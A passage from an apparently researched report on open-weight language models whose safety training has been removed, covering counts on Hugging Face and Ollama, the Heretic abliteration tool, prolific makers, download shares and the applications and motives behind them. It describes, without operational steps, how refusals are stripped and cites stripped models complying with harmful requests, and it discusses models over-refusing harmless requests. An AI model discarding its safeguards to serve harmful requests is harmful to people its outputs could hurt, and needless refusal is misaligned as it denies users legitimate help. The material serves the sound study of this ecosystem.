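All three censuses also miss models that people keep to themselves, post on other sites, or upload to Hugging Face without a name or description that shows they are stripped. Tracing family relations only partly helps with the last group, because Lin and colleagues could trace them only within the 17,104 models they had already collected. Most makers advertise that they have stripped a model, but those who don't are unlikely to appear in any of these figures.

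### A small part of a very large hub

*Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what makes models popular, gives a total of 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, almost the same date as 10a Labs' last data. The 12,182 stripped models in the census, excluding data sets, are 0.46% of that total. The share was similar the previous year. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the just over two million models then on the hub, and the list from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is 0.6% of the 1.86 million models counted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

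These percentages understate how often people remove safety training, because the hub also holds image generators, speech recognisers, classifiers and abandoned experiments, most of which never had any refusals to remove. A fairer comparison would use only language models that started out with safety training, but nobody has counted them. If they make up a tenth of the hub and the census missed half of the stripped models, the share would be about 9%. Even with assumptions this generous, stripped models are a minority of what people upload.

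The hub has kept growing since then. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, 23% more than in February. No census of stripped models covers those nine months.

### Growth before and after Heretic

Makers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months up to October 2025, and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months, according to 10a Labs. The increase coincided with the arrival of Heretic, the free tool that automates abliteration. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October and 132 in November, when they made up 55.5% of that month's originals. Their share was 54% in early 2026.

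The tool probably caused most of this increase. The models made with it carry its name, and they appeared within weeks of its release. Production had also shown no sign of rising sharply without it. Sokhansanj noticed growth slowing in the summer of 2025 and attributed this to a shortage of notable new models to modify. Earlier surges had followed the release of model families such as Llama 2 and Mistral.

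Heretic doesn't account for the whole increase. If it produced 54% of 338 models a month, people still made about 155 a month by other means, which is more than the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may also be Heretic models, because 21% of all the originals carry no information about technique. An average over 22 months also hides any growth during that period. The census includes only repositories that still existed when 10a Labs collected its data, so models that people uploaded in 2024 and later deleted are missing from the earlier months. This makes the increase look somewhat larger than it was.

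Total uploads seem to have grown much less than originals, which rose fourfold. 10a Labs counted between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026, including copies. Lin and colleagues had counted 872 in March 2025, up from 42 in April 2023. Their definition was broader, so the comparison is loose, but uploads other than originals clearly did not rise fourfold.

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, as reported in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). 10a Labs' percentages imply only about 800 originals by early March. Weidmann's figure covers almost three more months and may include repackaged copies, which could explain much of the gap. Weidmann also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes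 of its release.

The tool has changed which method makers prefer. In mid-2025, the list in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had about three fine-tuned models for every abliterated one. By May 2026, abliterated models outnumbered those stripped in other ways. NPR attributes this later finding to the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center, a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

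At the pace of early 2026, makers would have added roughly 3,000 more originals by the start of December. The actual number may be higher if they sped up, or lower if they ran out of interesting models to strip.

### The people who strip models

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original stripped model. The 61% that had published only one produced a little under a fifth of the originals. The 22 most prolific accounts produced 31% of the originals, or about 49 models each. One of them, huihui-ai, had published 192. Another account, MuXodious, used Heretic to strip models from 72 families in 79 days.

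Heretic brought in new people, and its users were more likely to make more than one model than people who used fine-tuning. The number of makers rose from about 640 to 1,055 after its release. Of Heretic's users, 48.7% stopped after one model, compared with between 69% and 75% of people who used fine-tuning. Heretic users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Fine-tuning takes more work, so it isn't surprising that fewer people do it twice.

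The number of stripped models is a poor guide to how many people object to refusals, because someone who has set up an automatic tool can apply it to each new release, even if nobody has asked for the result. The number of makers is a better guide but still not a good one, because a person can have several accounts and a team can share a single account.

Most makers seem to be individuals or small teams, as Sokhansanj also concluded from the account names. A few companies are also involved. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model from the creator of the Dolphin family, and other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it. Lin and colleagues name two others, WhiteRabbitNeo and OpenVoid AI, that have uploaded several series of stripped models for offensive cybersecurity.

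### The people who copy them

People other than the makers of stripped models do most of the repackaging. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 accounts that had published compressed copies of stripped models, and three of those accounts made 52% of the copies.

| Account | Copies of stripped models | Share of all such copies | How it chooses models |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | Takes public requests |
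| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | Looks for words such as "uncensored" |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | Converts models of all kinds |

The mradermacher account was already the largest in Sokhansanj's census, with 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. It describes itself as a team and converts models semi-automatically, and its public request page has attracted about 3,000 discussions. Its copies are therefore some evidence of demand, since somebody often asked for them. Copies from RichardErkhov, an account that describes itself as part of the same team, are weaker evidence. It has published more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary, and it processes stripped models along with the rest.

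A compressed copy is therefore weak evidence that its publisher wanted a model without refusals. Of the three, only Triangle104 clearly went looking for such models. A group of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers made another 218 copies, and an automated service called tensorblock made 127.

Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 models, an average of more than nine each, while the remaining originals average about two. 10a Labs argues that a model nobody has compressed is hardly available to application developers, who mostly want files that run on ordinary hardware. If so, many of the 3,471 originals probably have few users, and a handful of repackagers strongly influence which stripped models people can easily run.

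### From Llama towards Qwen

Meta's Llama was the usual starting point for stripped models until 2025. It accounts for 4,386 of the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, or 51%. Some of those may be based on other developers' models, because Sokhansanj partly relied on technical tags and other companies have built models on Llama's design. Alibaba's Qwen then caught up, rising from 16.6% of the stripped models published before March 2025 to 32.1% of those published afterwards. Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

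10a Labs found the same shift over a longer period. Models derived from Chinese originals made up 1% of new repositories in its census at the start of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The share has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese-derived repositories that 10a Labs could identify. Based on its percentages, Qwen and Llama each account for roughly 30% of all repositories over the whole period.

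Sokhansanj attributes Qwen's rise to its growing worldwide popularity, its skill in many languages and its thorough fine-tuning instructions. 10a Labs thinks that makers use what is available, and that Qwen has become one of the most widely used open-weight families. The most active makers' choices support this. Chinese models make up 61% of huihui-ai's originals, but MuXodious takes 83% of its models from Western developers and DavidAU, another prolific account, takes 69%. If makers had come to prefer Chinese models for stripping, the busiest would probably have moved in the same direction. A better test would compare Qwen's share of stripped models with its share of all modified models over the same months. If both shares rose together, Qwen's rise would not be specific to stripping.

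The share of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that their refusals may be harder to remove because of the way Microsoft trained them to reason. But the makers of stripped models may simply have lost interest in Phi, and a count of repositories doesn't show which explanation is right.

Makers of stripped models favour small ones. In 10a Labs' census, 41% of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and in Sokhansanj's the most common size was about 8 billion. Models of that size fit on a good home graphics card, so people can strip and use them without renting a machine.

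Some people now strip far larger models too. Stokel-Walker found that by November 2026 an account called Audnai was advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, the successor to Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter K3. It also offered an abliterated version of another leading Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and claimed that this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Researchers at Anthropic had got a similar result in September, when GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after they removed its safety restrictions.

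## What share of downloads and use goes to stripped models?

Stripped models probably receive between 1% and 9% of downloads of open-weight language models, and most of the evidence points to the lower half of that range. The range is wide because hubs count downloads badly and researchers disagree about which models to include. Nobody has measured what share of use goes to stripped models. The little evidence on models in use shows few signs that safety measures have been removed, but it would miss most cases of removal.

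### Downloads on Hugging Face

The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had 43.1 million downloads between them by September 2025. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837 of the repositories. If those were downloaded as often as the rest, the combined total would be about 48 million.

The top five accounts received 60.6% of these downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%. The repackager mradermacher alone had 9.2 million. The remaining nearly 1,300 accounts shared about 6 million downloads across almost 4,000 repositories, an average of roughly 1,500 per repository.

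Nobody seems to have published a download total for all language models on the hub, counted in the same way as the 43.1 million, so the share can only be estimated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* has the closest total. It uses Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025 to study how concentrated downloads are, and it counts 2.2 billion in all. The 43.1 million is 2.0% of that.

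The two numbers measure different things, however. The study counts at most one download per user, model and day, while Sokhansanj used the hub's public counter, which includes every repeat, so the stripped models' share looks too large. The study also covers every kind of model, including image generators and classifiers that have no refusals to remove, which makes the share look too small.

A total based on raw counts would fix the first problem. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, an article about the same study, gives 2.7 billion downloads for Chinese models, a 44.2% share, which implies about 6.1 billion in all. The article describes these as figures for popular new models, yet 6.1 billion is more than the total for all models since 2020. That is hardly possible unless the downloads were counted differently, so the 6.1 billion presumably comes from the study's public dashboard,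 which doesn't remove repeats. Stripped models accounted for 0.7% of the 6.1 billion.

The second problem matters more. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* covers the accounts that receive about 80% of the hub's downloads. Among downloads from these accounts where the model's size was known, 92.48% were of models with fewer than a billion parameters. Most models that small do jobs such as search and classification. If 7.5% of the 6.1 billion downloads went to models large enough to hold a conversation, that would be about 460 million downloads, and stripped models would account for 9% of them.

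The true share is probably lower than 9%. The 6.1 billion downloads leave out older language models, and newer models tend to be larger, so more than 7.5% of those downloads probably went to language models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that the average downloaded model in 2025 had 17 times as many parameters as in 2020. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models by region, also suggests a larger total. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million by March 2026. The scale on the report's chart runs to 1.2 billion for each region. A total of one or two billion for ordinary language models is therefore plausible, though it would have been smaller in September 2025. The stripped models' share would be about 4% if the total were one billion and about 2% if it were two billion.

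### What happens when base models count as uncensored

Changing the definition of "uncensored" can affect these results more than changing the total. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* lists 11,598 models and reports an average of 15,461 downloads each, which multiplies out to about 179 million downloads by July 2025. That is four times as many as Sokhansanj found on the same hub two months later. Out of a billion downloads, it would be 18% instead of 4%.

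The longer list has about a third more entries, but that explains only a small part of the difference, because its average entry has nearly three times as many downloads. Over 19 million of the downloads are of Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that nobody stripped. It is one of 25 models on the list with more than a million downloads each, so those 25 together must have at least 43 million, as many as all of Sokhansanj's repositories combined.

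Without Mistral-7B-v0.1, the total is still about 160 million downloads. The list also includes other base models and some ordinary chat models, several of them very popular. These probably account for much of the 160 million, but the published totals don't separate them from the stripped models. The 179 million is a reasonable estimate of how often people download models that will answer harmful requests, but a much weaker measure of how often they choose a model because someone removed its refusals.

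Sokhansanj's keyword search made errors in both directions too, but its 43.1 million is closer to a count of deliberate removal.

### What Hugging Face counts as a download

A recorded download doesn't always mean that someone received a model. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts every request for one small file in each repository, usually a settings file called config.json. This includes requests that return information about the file but not the file itself. A program that checks for updates whenever it starts can therefore add to the count without downloading anything.

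For GGUF files, the hub counts each file's downloads separately, because each file is a complete model. A repository often offers the same model at a dozen levels of precision, so someone who copies the whole repository adds a dozen downloads. More than half of the stripped repositories contain GGUF files, so this probably inflates their download total more than the count for a model like Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though Hugging Face thinks most people download just one file.

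Automated repeat downloads probably have a larger effect, and they inflate ordinary models' share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests each download OPT-125M, a tiny, old model that hardly anyone uses. Companies' rented machines also download models repeatedly, and they probably run mostly ordinary ones. If one such machine downloads an ordinary model every day for a year, while 100 hobbyists each download a stripped model once and keep it, the counter shows 365 downloads for the ordinary model and 100 for the stripped one. Stripped models may therefore have a larger share of home users than of downloads.

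Download counts also miss copies that people share in other ways. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models on their list had spread to five other platforms. Sokhansanj considers those platforms much less popular than Hugging Face, so they may not add many users. Nobody can count files that people share directly or keep on a company network.

In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a 2026 discussion on Hugging Face's forum, users reported that all-time download totals fell from one day to the next. A correction to the data could explain the drops, but people outside the company can't tell whether it does.

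### Pulls on Ollama

Ollama's own library is easier to work with, because one page lists every model and its number of pulls. On 9 May 2026, it listed about 230 models with a total of 858 million pulls. Of those pulls, 94.5 million were for embedding models, which convert text to numbers for searching and never refuse anything. The remaining models had 763 million pulls, including 114.1 million for Llama 3.1.

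Eight models have "uncensored" in their name or description. The most popular is llama2-uncensored, with 2.6 million pulls, and together they have 10.6 million, or 1.4%. Including four other Dolphin models that don't carry the label raises the total to 17.5 million, or 2.3%. The largest of the four, dolphin3, has 3.8 million pulls but may not belong in this count. Ollama describes it as a general-purpose model, and somebody has since published an abliterated version, presumably because the original still refused some requests.

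Automated pulls badly distort these figures. In December 2025, Ollama showed 81,700 pulls for llama-pro, an obscure model for programming and specialist subjects that had been available for over a year. Less than five months later, it showed 856,000. Other neglected models' counts rose by almost exactly the same amount, whether or not the models refused harmful requests.

| Model | Type | Versions offered | Pulls, December 2025 | Pulls, May 2026 | Gain |
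|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1 | Ordinary, very popular | 93 | 107.6 million | 114.1 million | 6.5 million |
| llama-pro | Ordinary, obscure | 33 | 81,700 | 856,000 | 774,300 |
| llama3-gradient | Ordinary, obscure | 35 | 140,900 | 936,200 | 795,300 |
| dolphincoder | Labelled uncensored | 35 | 141,100 | 940,100 | 799,000 |
| megadolphin | Dolphin family | 19 | 58,600 | 538,700 | 480,100 |
| llama2-uncensored | Labelled uncensored | 34 | 1.5 million | 2.6 million | About 1.1 million |

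The most likely explanation for these gains is that one or more programs went through the library and requested each version of each model many times. People don't suddenly take the same interest in dozens of forgotten models, and the gains also depend on how many versions of a model the library offers, in different sizes and levels of precision. Models with about 35 versions gained around 800,000 pulls, and models with about 19 gained around 480,000. Codeup, an old programming model with 19 versions, had 559,500 pulls in May, almost the same as megadolphin. Nearly all of its pulls may be automated.

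This affects stripped models more than popular ones, because 800,000 extra pulls barely change Llama 3.1's count but can multiply an obscure model's several times over. Six of the eight labelled models appear in Ollama's December listings. Their combined pulls rose from 4.0 million then to 9.4 million by May, or 135%, while Llama 3.1's rose 6%. Those totals alone don't show that demand for stripped models more than doubled.

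A rough correction for automated pulls is to subtract 800,000 from each of the five labelled models with at least 34 versions and 500,000 from each of the three with 15 to 18, which leaves 5.1 million of the 10.6 million. Correcting the rest of the library in the same way would reduce the 763 million, but not below about 590 million, even if every model lost 800,000. The labelled models' share is then between 0.7% and 0.9%, or between 1.3% and 1.7% with the whole Dolphin family included. This assumes that the automated pulls began after the December listings, and any earlier ones would still be in the figures.

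### Abliterated models outside the official library

Ollama's official library has no models with "abliterated" in the name, and its most recent Dolphin model is based on Llama 3.1. Anyone who wants a stripped version of a newer model has to use one that another user has uploaded to their own Ollama account or find a file elsewhere.

One such account belongs to huihui-ai, the most prolific maker in the 10a Labs census. In the first half of 2026, Ollama showed about 1.8 million pulls for the account's models. Many of these models keep the original model's name, so the two are easy to compare.

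| Model | Pulls of the original, May 2026 | Pulls of huihui-ai's abliterated version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 million | 672,800 | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 36.5 million | 79,300 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 28.5 million | 175,300 | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss | 9.5 million | 37,800 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9.3 million | 135,600 | 1.5% |

Across these five, the abliterated versions had 0.7% as many pulls as the originals. This comparison doesn't depend on finding the right total, because both versions started from the same model and the same registry counts their pulls. The automated pulls also don't seem to have included this account's models. Those with dozens of versions lack the hundreds of thousands of extra pulls that similar models in the official library have, and one with 40 versions has only 12,300.

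The ratios are minimums, since other users have uploaded stripped versions of the same models. They also partly reflect that stripped versions are harder to find. A new user who types the name of a popular model gets the official version, but has to know about or search for a stripped version from a user account. The model dolphin3, which is in the official library, has twice as many pulls as all of huihui-ai's models combined, probably in part because it is easier to find.

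### Servers left open to the internet

Pull counts show which models people downloaded, but a scan of computers can show which ones they have installed. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelOne researchers worked with Censys, which maps devices on the internet, to look for computers exposed this way. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 in 130 countries, some on home connections and others in data centres.

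Most machines ran well-known models. Llama was the most common family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the order stayed the same whether the researchers counted machines, days or individual observations. SecurityWeek lists the next two as Qwen3 and Nomic-Bert, which is an embedding model.

At least 201 machines, or 0.11% of the total, used a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to drop its safety rules. SentinelOne calls the number a lower bound because the researchers could see only the prompts that machines revealed when queried. They also had little chance to examine many of the machines, since more than a third appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 stayed online and produced most of the observations. If all 201 were in that core, they would make up 0.9% of it.

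These figures don't show how many people run stripped models. The prompts are jailbreaks, which people running stripped models have less need for. The published results also group models by family, so a machine with a Dolphin version of Llama would presumably appear under Llama. The average machine had three or four models installed, and one of them could be stripped without affecting the rankings.

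The machines aren't typical either. Their owners have left them open to strangers, often without a password, which suggests that many are careless or inexperienced. Someone who deliberately runs a stripped model for a private purpose may be more likely to keep it off the internet. Searching the same machines for model names that contain "uncensored", "abliterated" or "dolphin" would be a much better way to learn about stripped models than studying the prompts.

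### Stripped models on hosted services

Some people use open-weight models through a company that runs them, and their use doesn't appear in any download count. OpenRouter is a large service that passes requests to many such companies. When Sokhansanj checked its catalogue in October 2025, only one of the 529 models (0.2%) was uncensored.

This could mean that few people want to rent stripped models, or that few companies want to offer them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* points out that OpenRouter's users and selection are limited, and that its usage figures lean towards models that people can't easily rent elsewhere. That ought to raise stripped models' share of the figures, if hosting companies were willing to run them. The catalogue shows what companies offer, not how much people use it, so even one stripped model could receive a lot of requests.

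Other services offer many more. Featherless' *Best uncensored AI models 2026* advertises 781 models under the company's "uncensored" filter and recommends one of huihui-ai's abliterated Qwen models for general use. Customers can rent a stripped model without downloading anything or owning a powerful computer. But a company can easily advertise a long list of models, whether or not people use them. Featherless says that it doesn't log prompts, so there would be no logs showing what its customers do with the models.

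Hosting weakens any conclusion about use drawn from downloads, because a company may serve thousands of customers from a single download. Many companies host ordinary models, which could make stripped models' share of use lower than their share of downloads. A popular companion app built on a stripped model could make it higher.

### Combining the estimates

| Measure | Stripped models' share | Main problem |
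|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, all kinds of model, repeats removed from the total only | 2.0% | Counts the two sides differently |
| Hugging Face, all kinds of model, raw counts | 0.7% | Includes models that never had refusals |
| Hugging Face, language models only | 2% to 9% | Depends on a guess at the total |
| Ollama's official library, corrected | 0.7% to 1.7% | Has few recent stripped models |
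| Five models on Ollama, originals against one account | 0.7% | Leaves out other accounts |
| Exposed servers with "uncensored" prompts | At least 0.1% | Counts prompts, not weights |
| OpenRouter's catalogue, October 2025 | 0.2% | Counts models on offer, not requests |

The estimates for language models on Hugging Face and for Ollama come closest to measuring the share of downloads and use that goes to stripped models, and they put it between 1% and 9%. The lower end allows for stripped models on Ollama that aren't in the official library. The share would reach the upper end only if ordinary language models had fewer than 500 million downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025, which seems unlikely given how many downloads *The ATOM Report* found.

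The share is higher on Hugging Face, probably because people who only want a working chatbot can get one from Ollama with a single command. Those who want an unusual version of a model have to search through the millions on Hugging Face. The same person may appear in both counts, so the two shares can't be added together.

The totals for stripped models on Hugging Face date from September 2025, before Heretic and the surge in new stripped models that followed it. Some of the newer models are very popular. In June 2026, Hugging Face showed 437,000 downloads for one uncensored version of a small Gemma 4 model. Abliterlitics reports about 2 million downloads for another uncensored version of the same model, 36 times as many as for the next most popular version in its comparison. Those 2 million downloads are equal to nearly 5% of the September 2025 total for all 8,608 repositories of stripped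 models.

The popular version was also the most damaged in the comparison. It lost 20.9 points on an arithmetic test and complied with only 72.0% of harmful requests. Abliterlitics attributes the version's popularity to a story that an AI agent had built it alone and to promotion by a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter. Many of the 2 million downloads may therefore reflect curiosity rather than regular use.

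Downloads of ordinary models have also grown quickly, so more downloads of stripped models don't necessarily mean a larger share. The Chinese models' lead of over 400 million downloads built up in about seven months, and it is nearly ten times the 43.1 million downloads of stripped models over more than two years.

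## Who uses stripped models, and what for?

When people run a model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they ask it, so researchers have studied the applications that people build on stripped models and then publish or sell. The most common are chatbots, sexual role-play services, security tools and programs that process documents.

### What people build

10a Labs searched GitHub for such applications, using the names of stripped models, phrases that describe applications, and topic tags. This produced 44,705 candidate projects, which an AI model narrowed to the 1,643 mentioned earlier. Of these, 37% are general-purpose chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% are for document processing. Sexual role-play and fiction account for 92 projects, or 6%, and the rest include coding tools and other specialised programs.

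10a Labs used an AI model to sort the projects, and no person checked the results. The company classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because people could use them for good or ill, and reported none as harmless. Even a program that sorts household bills would count as ambiguous if it ran on a stripped model. 10a Labs argues that the developers of these projects left out safety constraints on purpose.

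The cybersecurity tools and nine dedicated malware generators total 266 projects, so even if all of them were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must do something else. Most of those presumably qualify under the last part of the definition, content that exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include anything from fraud scripts to legal erotica.

Lin and colleagues found a much lower figure in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They searched GitHub for the names of models on their uncensored list and found 1,045 projects. Two security specialists spent seven days reviewing the documentation and code, and agreed that 229 projects actually used one of the models. Most were assistants that people run on their own machines for harmless purposes. Only 14 (6%) were malicious: 11 for sexual or offensive role-play, including one that imitates Hitler, and three for sexual fiction. The Hitler imitator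 runs on a small base model, so making it didn't require removing any safety measures.

The two studies disagree partly because Lin and colleagues allowed for harmless projects and 10a Labs did not. None of the 14 projects that Lin and colleagues labeled malicious was a hacking tool, while 10a Labs, which searched more widely and covered a later period, found hundreds of security tools. The smaller study has more trustworthy labels, because people read the code, but it doesn't cover projects that appeared after mid-2025.

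Public code is a skewed sample. People who only chat with a stripped model in a program such as LM Studio write no code, so neither study includes them. Companies with private code and careful criminals are also missing. A student's abandoned experiment counts as much as a program with thousands of users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of likes), an average of seven each. GitHub also shows at most 1,000 results per search, which probably hid many projects in Chinese and Japanese.

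Commercial services look quite different. Lin and colleagues collected 853 web applications from seven directories, two of which list only adult chatbots, and found 188 that appeared to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind 65 of these from settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic, and 52 of the 65 used at least one model from the uncensored list. Sexual role-play was by far the most common service, with 37 applications, followed by uncensored chat with 15, hacking or malicious code with 10, and sexual fiction with eight. Some applications offered more than one of these services.

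Role-play was bound to be common in a sample drawn partly from adult directories, so these numbers describe the market for uncensored services and are weak evidence about web applications in general. The researchers also classed all sexual role-play and fiction as malicious, including legal content. By that definition, 43 of the 52 applications are malicious, compared with 10 if only hacking and malicious code count.

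| Sample | How the researchers chose it | Most common use | Share called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, 1,643 GitHub projects | Keywords and tags, sorted by an AI model | General chatbots | 25% |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 229 GitHub projects | Model names, checked by two people | Uncensored chat | 6% |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 52 web applications | Directories of uncensored and adult services | Sexual role-play | 83%, or 19% for hacking and malicious code alone |

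### Why so many projects use Dolphin

Of the 1,643 GitHub projects, 499 use Dolphin models. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, created the Dolphin family. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave him a grant of undisclosed size, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI*. Several cloud companies later lent computing power.

Dolphin leads mostly because it is in Ollama's official library. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the projects, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14%. The timing also suggests that ease of installation matters more than the number of models available. Developers published about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic made stripped models plentiful.

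10a Labs attributes the 2025 rise in projects built on stripped models to the growing maturity of Ollama, but the rise could also reflect growth in AI projects of every kind. A count of similar projects built on ordinary models would help to settle this.

If developers choose Dolphin because it is convenient, their choice is weak evidence that they wanted a model without refusals. Someone who needs a program to sort documents may pick Dolphin only because it is easy to install. This undermines 10a Labs' argument that the developers of the ambiguous projects deliberately chose to do without safeguards.

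Operators of commercial services seem to choose more carefully. The most common uncensored model in the 52 web applications was MythoMax-L2-13b, a model suited to role-play and fiction, which appeared in 18 of them. The most common Dolphin model appeared in six. The most popular GitHub projects also tend to use models other than Dolphin. Only 109 projects are built on huihui-ai's abliterated models, but they have 4,264 stars, over a third of the total.

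### Refusals of harmless requests

The reason for removing refusals with the widest appeal is that models turn down harmless requests. Hartford's *Uncensored Models* gives an example from the training data of an early open assistant. A user asks for help with a spy puzzle, hiding the words "meet me tonight" in a list of quotations about success, and the assistant replies that it can't assist with espionage.

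A person with this complaint can't easily remove only the mistaken refusals, because the editing methods described earlier reduce refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. A nurse who edits a model because it declines questions about overdoses would also remove its refusals about explosives, even if the nurse had no objection to those.

How much removal this explains depends on how often current models refuse harmless requests, and sellers' figures are little help in estimating that. OpenRouter's *New Privacy-Focused Provider Drop*, which announces a stripped model from the company Venice.ai, gives refusal rates of 2.2% for that model, 71% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4o-mini. The prompts can't have been everyday ones, because hardly anyone would use an assistant that declined two thirds of their requests. They were presumably chosen to provoke refusals, and many may have been harmful.

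Researchers usually measure over-refusal with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Testing this motive properly would require recent results from such prompts on the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that people most often strip. Hartford's puzzle can't substitute for those results because it dates from 2023, and developers such as OpenAI now train refusals differently.

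Models' descriptions offer some indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions on their list for words that indicate what each model is for, and the results were 93% accurate in a check of 100 models. They identified 1,390 models (12% of the list) for professional tasks such as medical advice, coding and security, where models are especially likely to refuse legitimate questions. Sexual role-play accounted for 30%. Another 44% advertise uncensored content in general, though, and people annoyed by pointless refusals could be using any of those. Neither study of applications asked developers for their reasons.

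### Fiction, security testing and research

Writers have a simple reason to use stripped models. Hartford points out that a novel may need characters who torture and murder, as *Game of Thrones* does, and that many models with safety training won't help write them. Erotic role-play with a program on one's own computer involves nobody else and is legal for adults in many places. One reader commented under Hartford's essay that the talk of principle was a cover for wanting erotic role-play. Judging by the web applications and the models' descriptions, sexual content is a very common use, and people are willing to pay for it. At least seven in ten of the 52 web applications charge by subscription or credits.

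Security testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, so they need working attack code and convincing phishing emails. A model's refusal delays the tester, while a criminal can use a stripped model. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice accepts cybersecurity research as a legitimate use, and WhiteRabbitNeo sells a service to security testers. But a model can't check whether a system's owner has given permission. One GitHub user maintains two tools based on an old Dolphin model and openly presents them as aids for criminal hacking and malware. The more popular tool has 201 stars.

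Some research on harmful content would also be difficult with a model that refuses to produce it. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, told NPR that law enforcement might use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks. Lin and colleagues used uncensored models to generate a benchmark of harmful questions and answers for their study. These are good reasons for such models to exist, but they probably apply to only a small share of users.

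### Objections to companies setting the limits

Many makers of stripped models object to a company deciding what a model on someone else's computer will answer. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," writes Hartford, who compares a model to a toaster or a knife. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann also fears that power will become permanently entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

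This argument is most persuasive when the limits are political. Someone in Taipei whose Chinese model won't write a poem about Taiwan's sovereignty had no say in that rule and has good reason to remove it. Hartford makes the same point about American values, which early open models inherited from ChatGPT, and wants every religious and political group to have its own model. On this view, a model without refusals is a neutral base to which each group adds the rules it prefers.

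The argument works less well for bombs and methamphetamine, on which most cultures agree. Hartford concedes that spreading such instructions isn't a worthy goal and that refusals are "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots. The comparison with a knife also leaves out the people its owner might hurt. Hartford answers that responsibility lies with the user, but blaming the user afterwards doesn't prevent the harm. As for Weidmann's fear about power, stripping an open-weight model removes its refusals but doesn't make it as capable as the best closed models.

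Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, the page for a model with 92,782 downloads in one month, makes a more practical version of the argument to businesses. It lists four problems with hosted models such as ChatGPT. The models' owners control the system prompt, change or withdraw versions without warning, apply the same safety rules to every customer, and can see every query. A business could solve three of these by running an ordinary Llama model on its own machine, so only the complaint about safety rules is a reason to choose a stripped model.

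### Venice.ai

Venice.ai has built its business partly on these objections. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded it in 2024 as a private and less restricted alternative to ChatGPT. By July 2026 it had more than 3.5 million registered users and had just raised $65 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). Venice says it became profitable in the first quarter of 2026.

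The stripped Mistral model that Venice commissioned from Dolphin's creator has 24 billion parameters. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025), the model's sales page, calls it a collaboration and dates its release to 9 July 2025. Customers pay $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of text) they send and $0.90 per million the model writes. Venice also sells a more expensive model for role-play and a version of the Chinese model GLM 4.7 Flash whose refusals somebody removed with Heretic. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 77 projects that use either Venice's service or the commissioned model.

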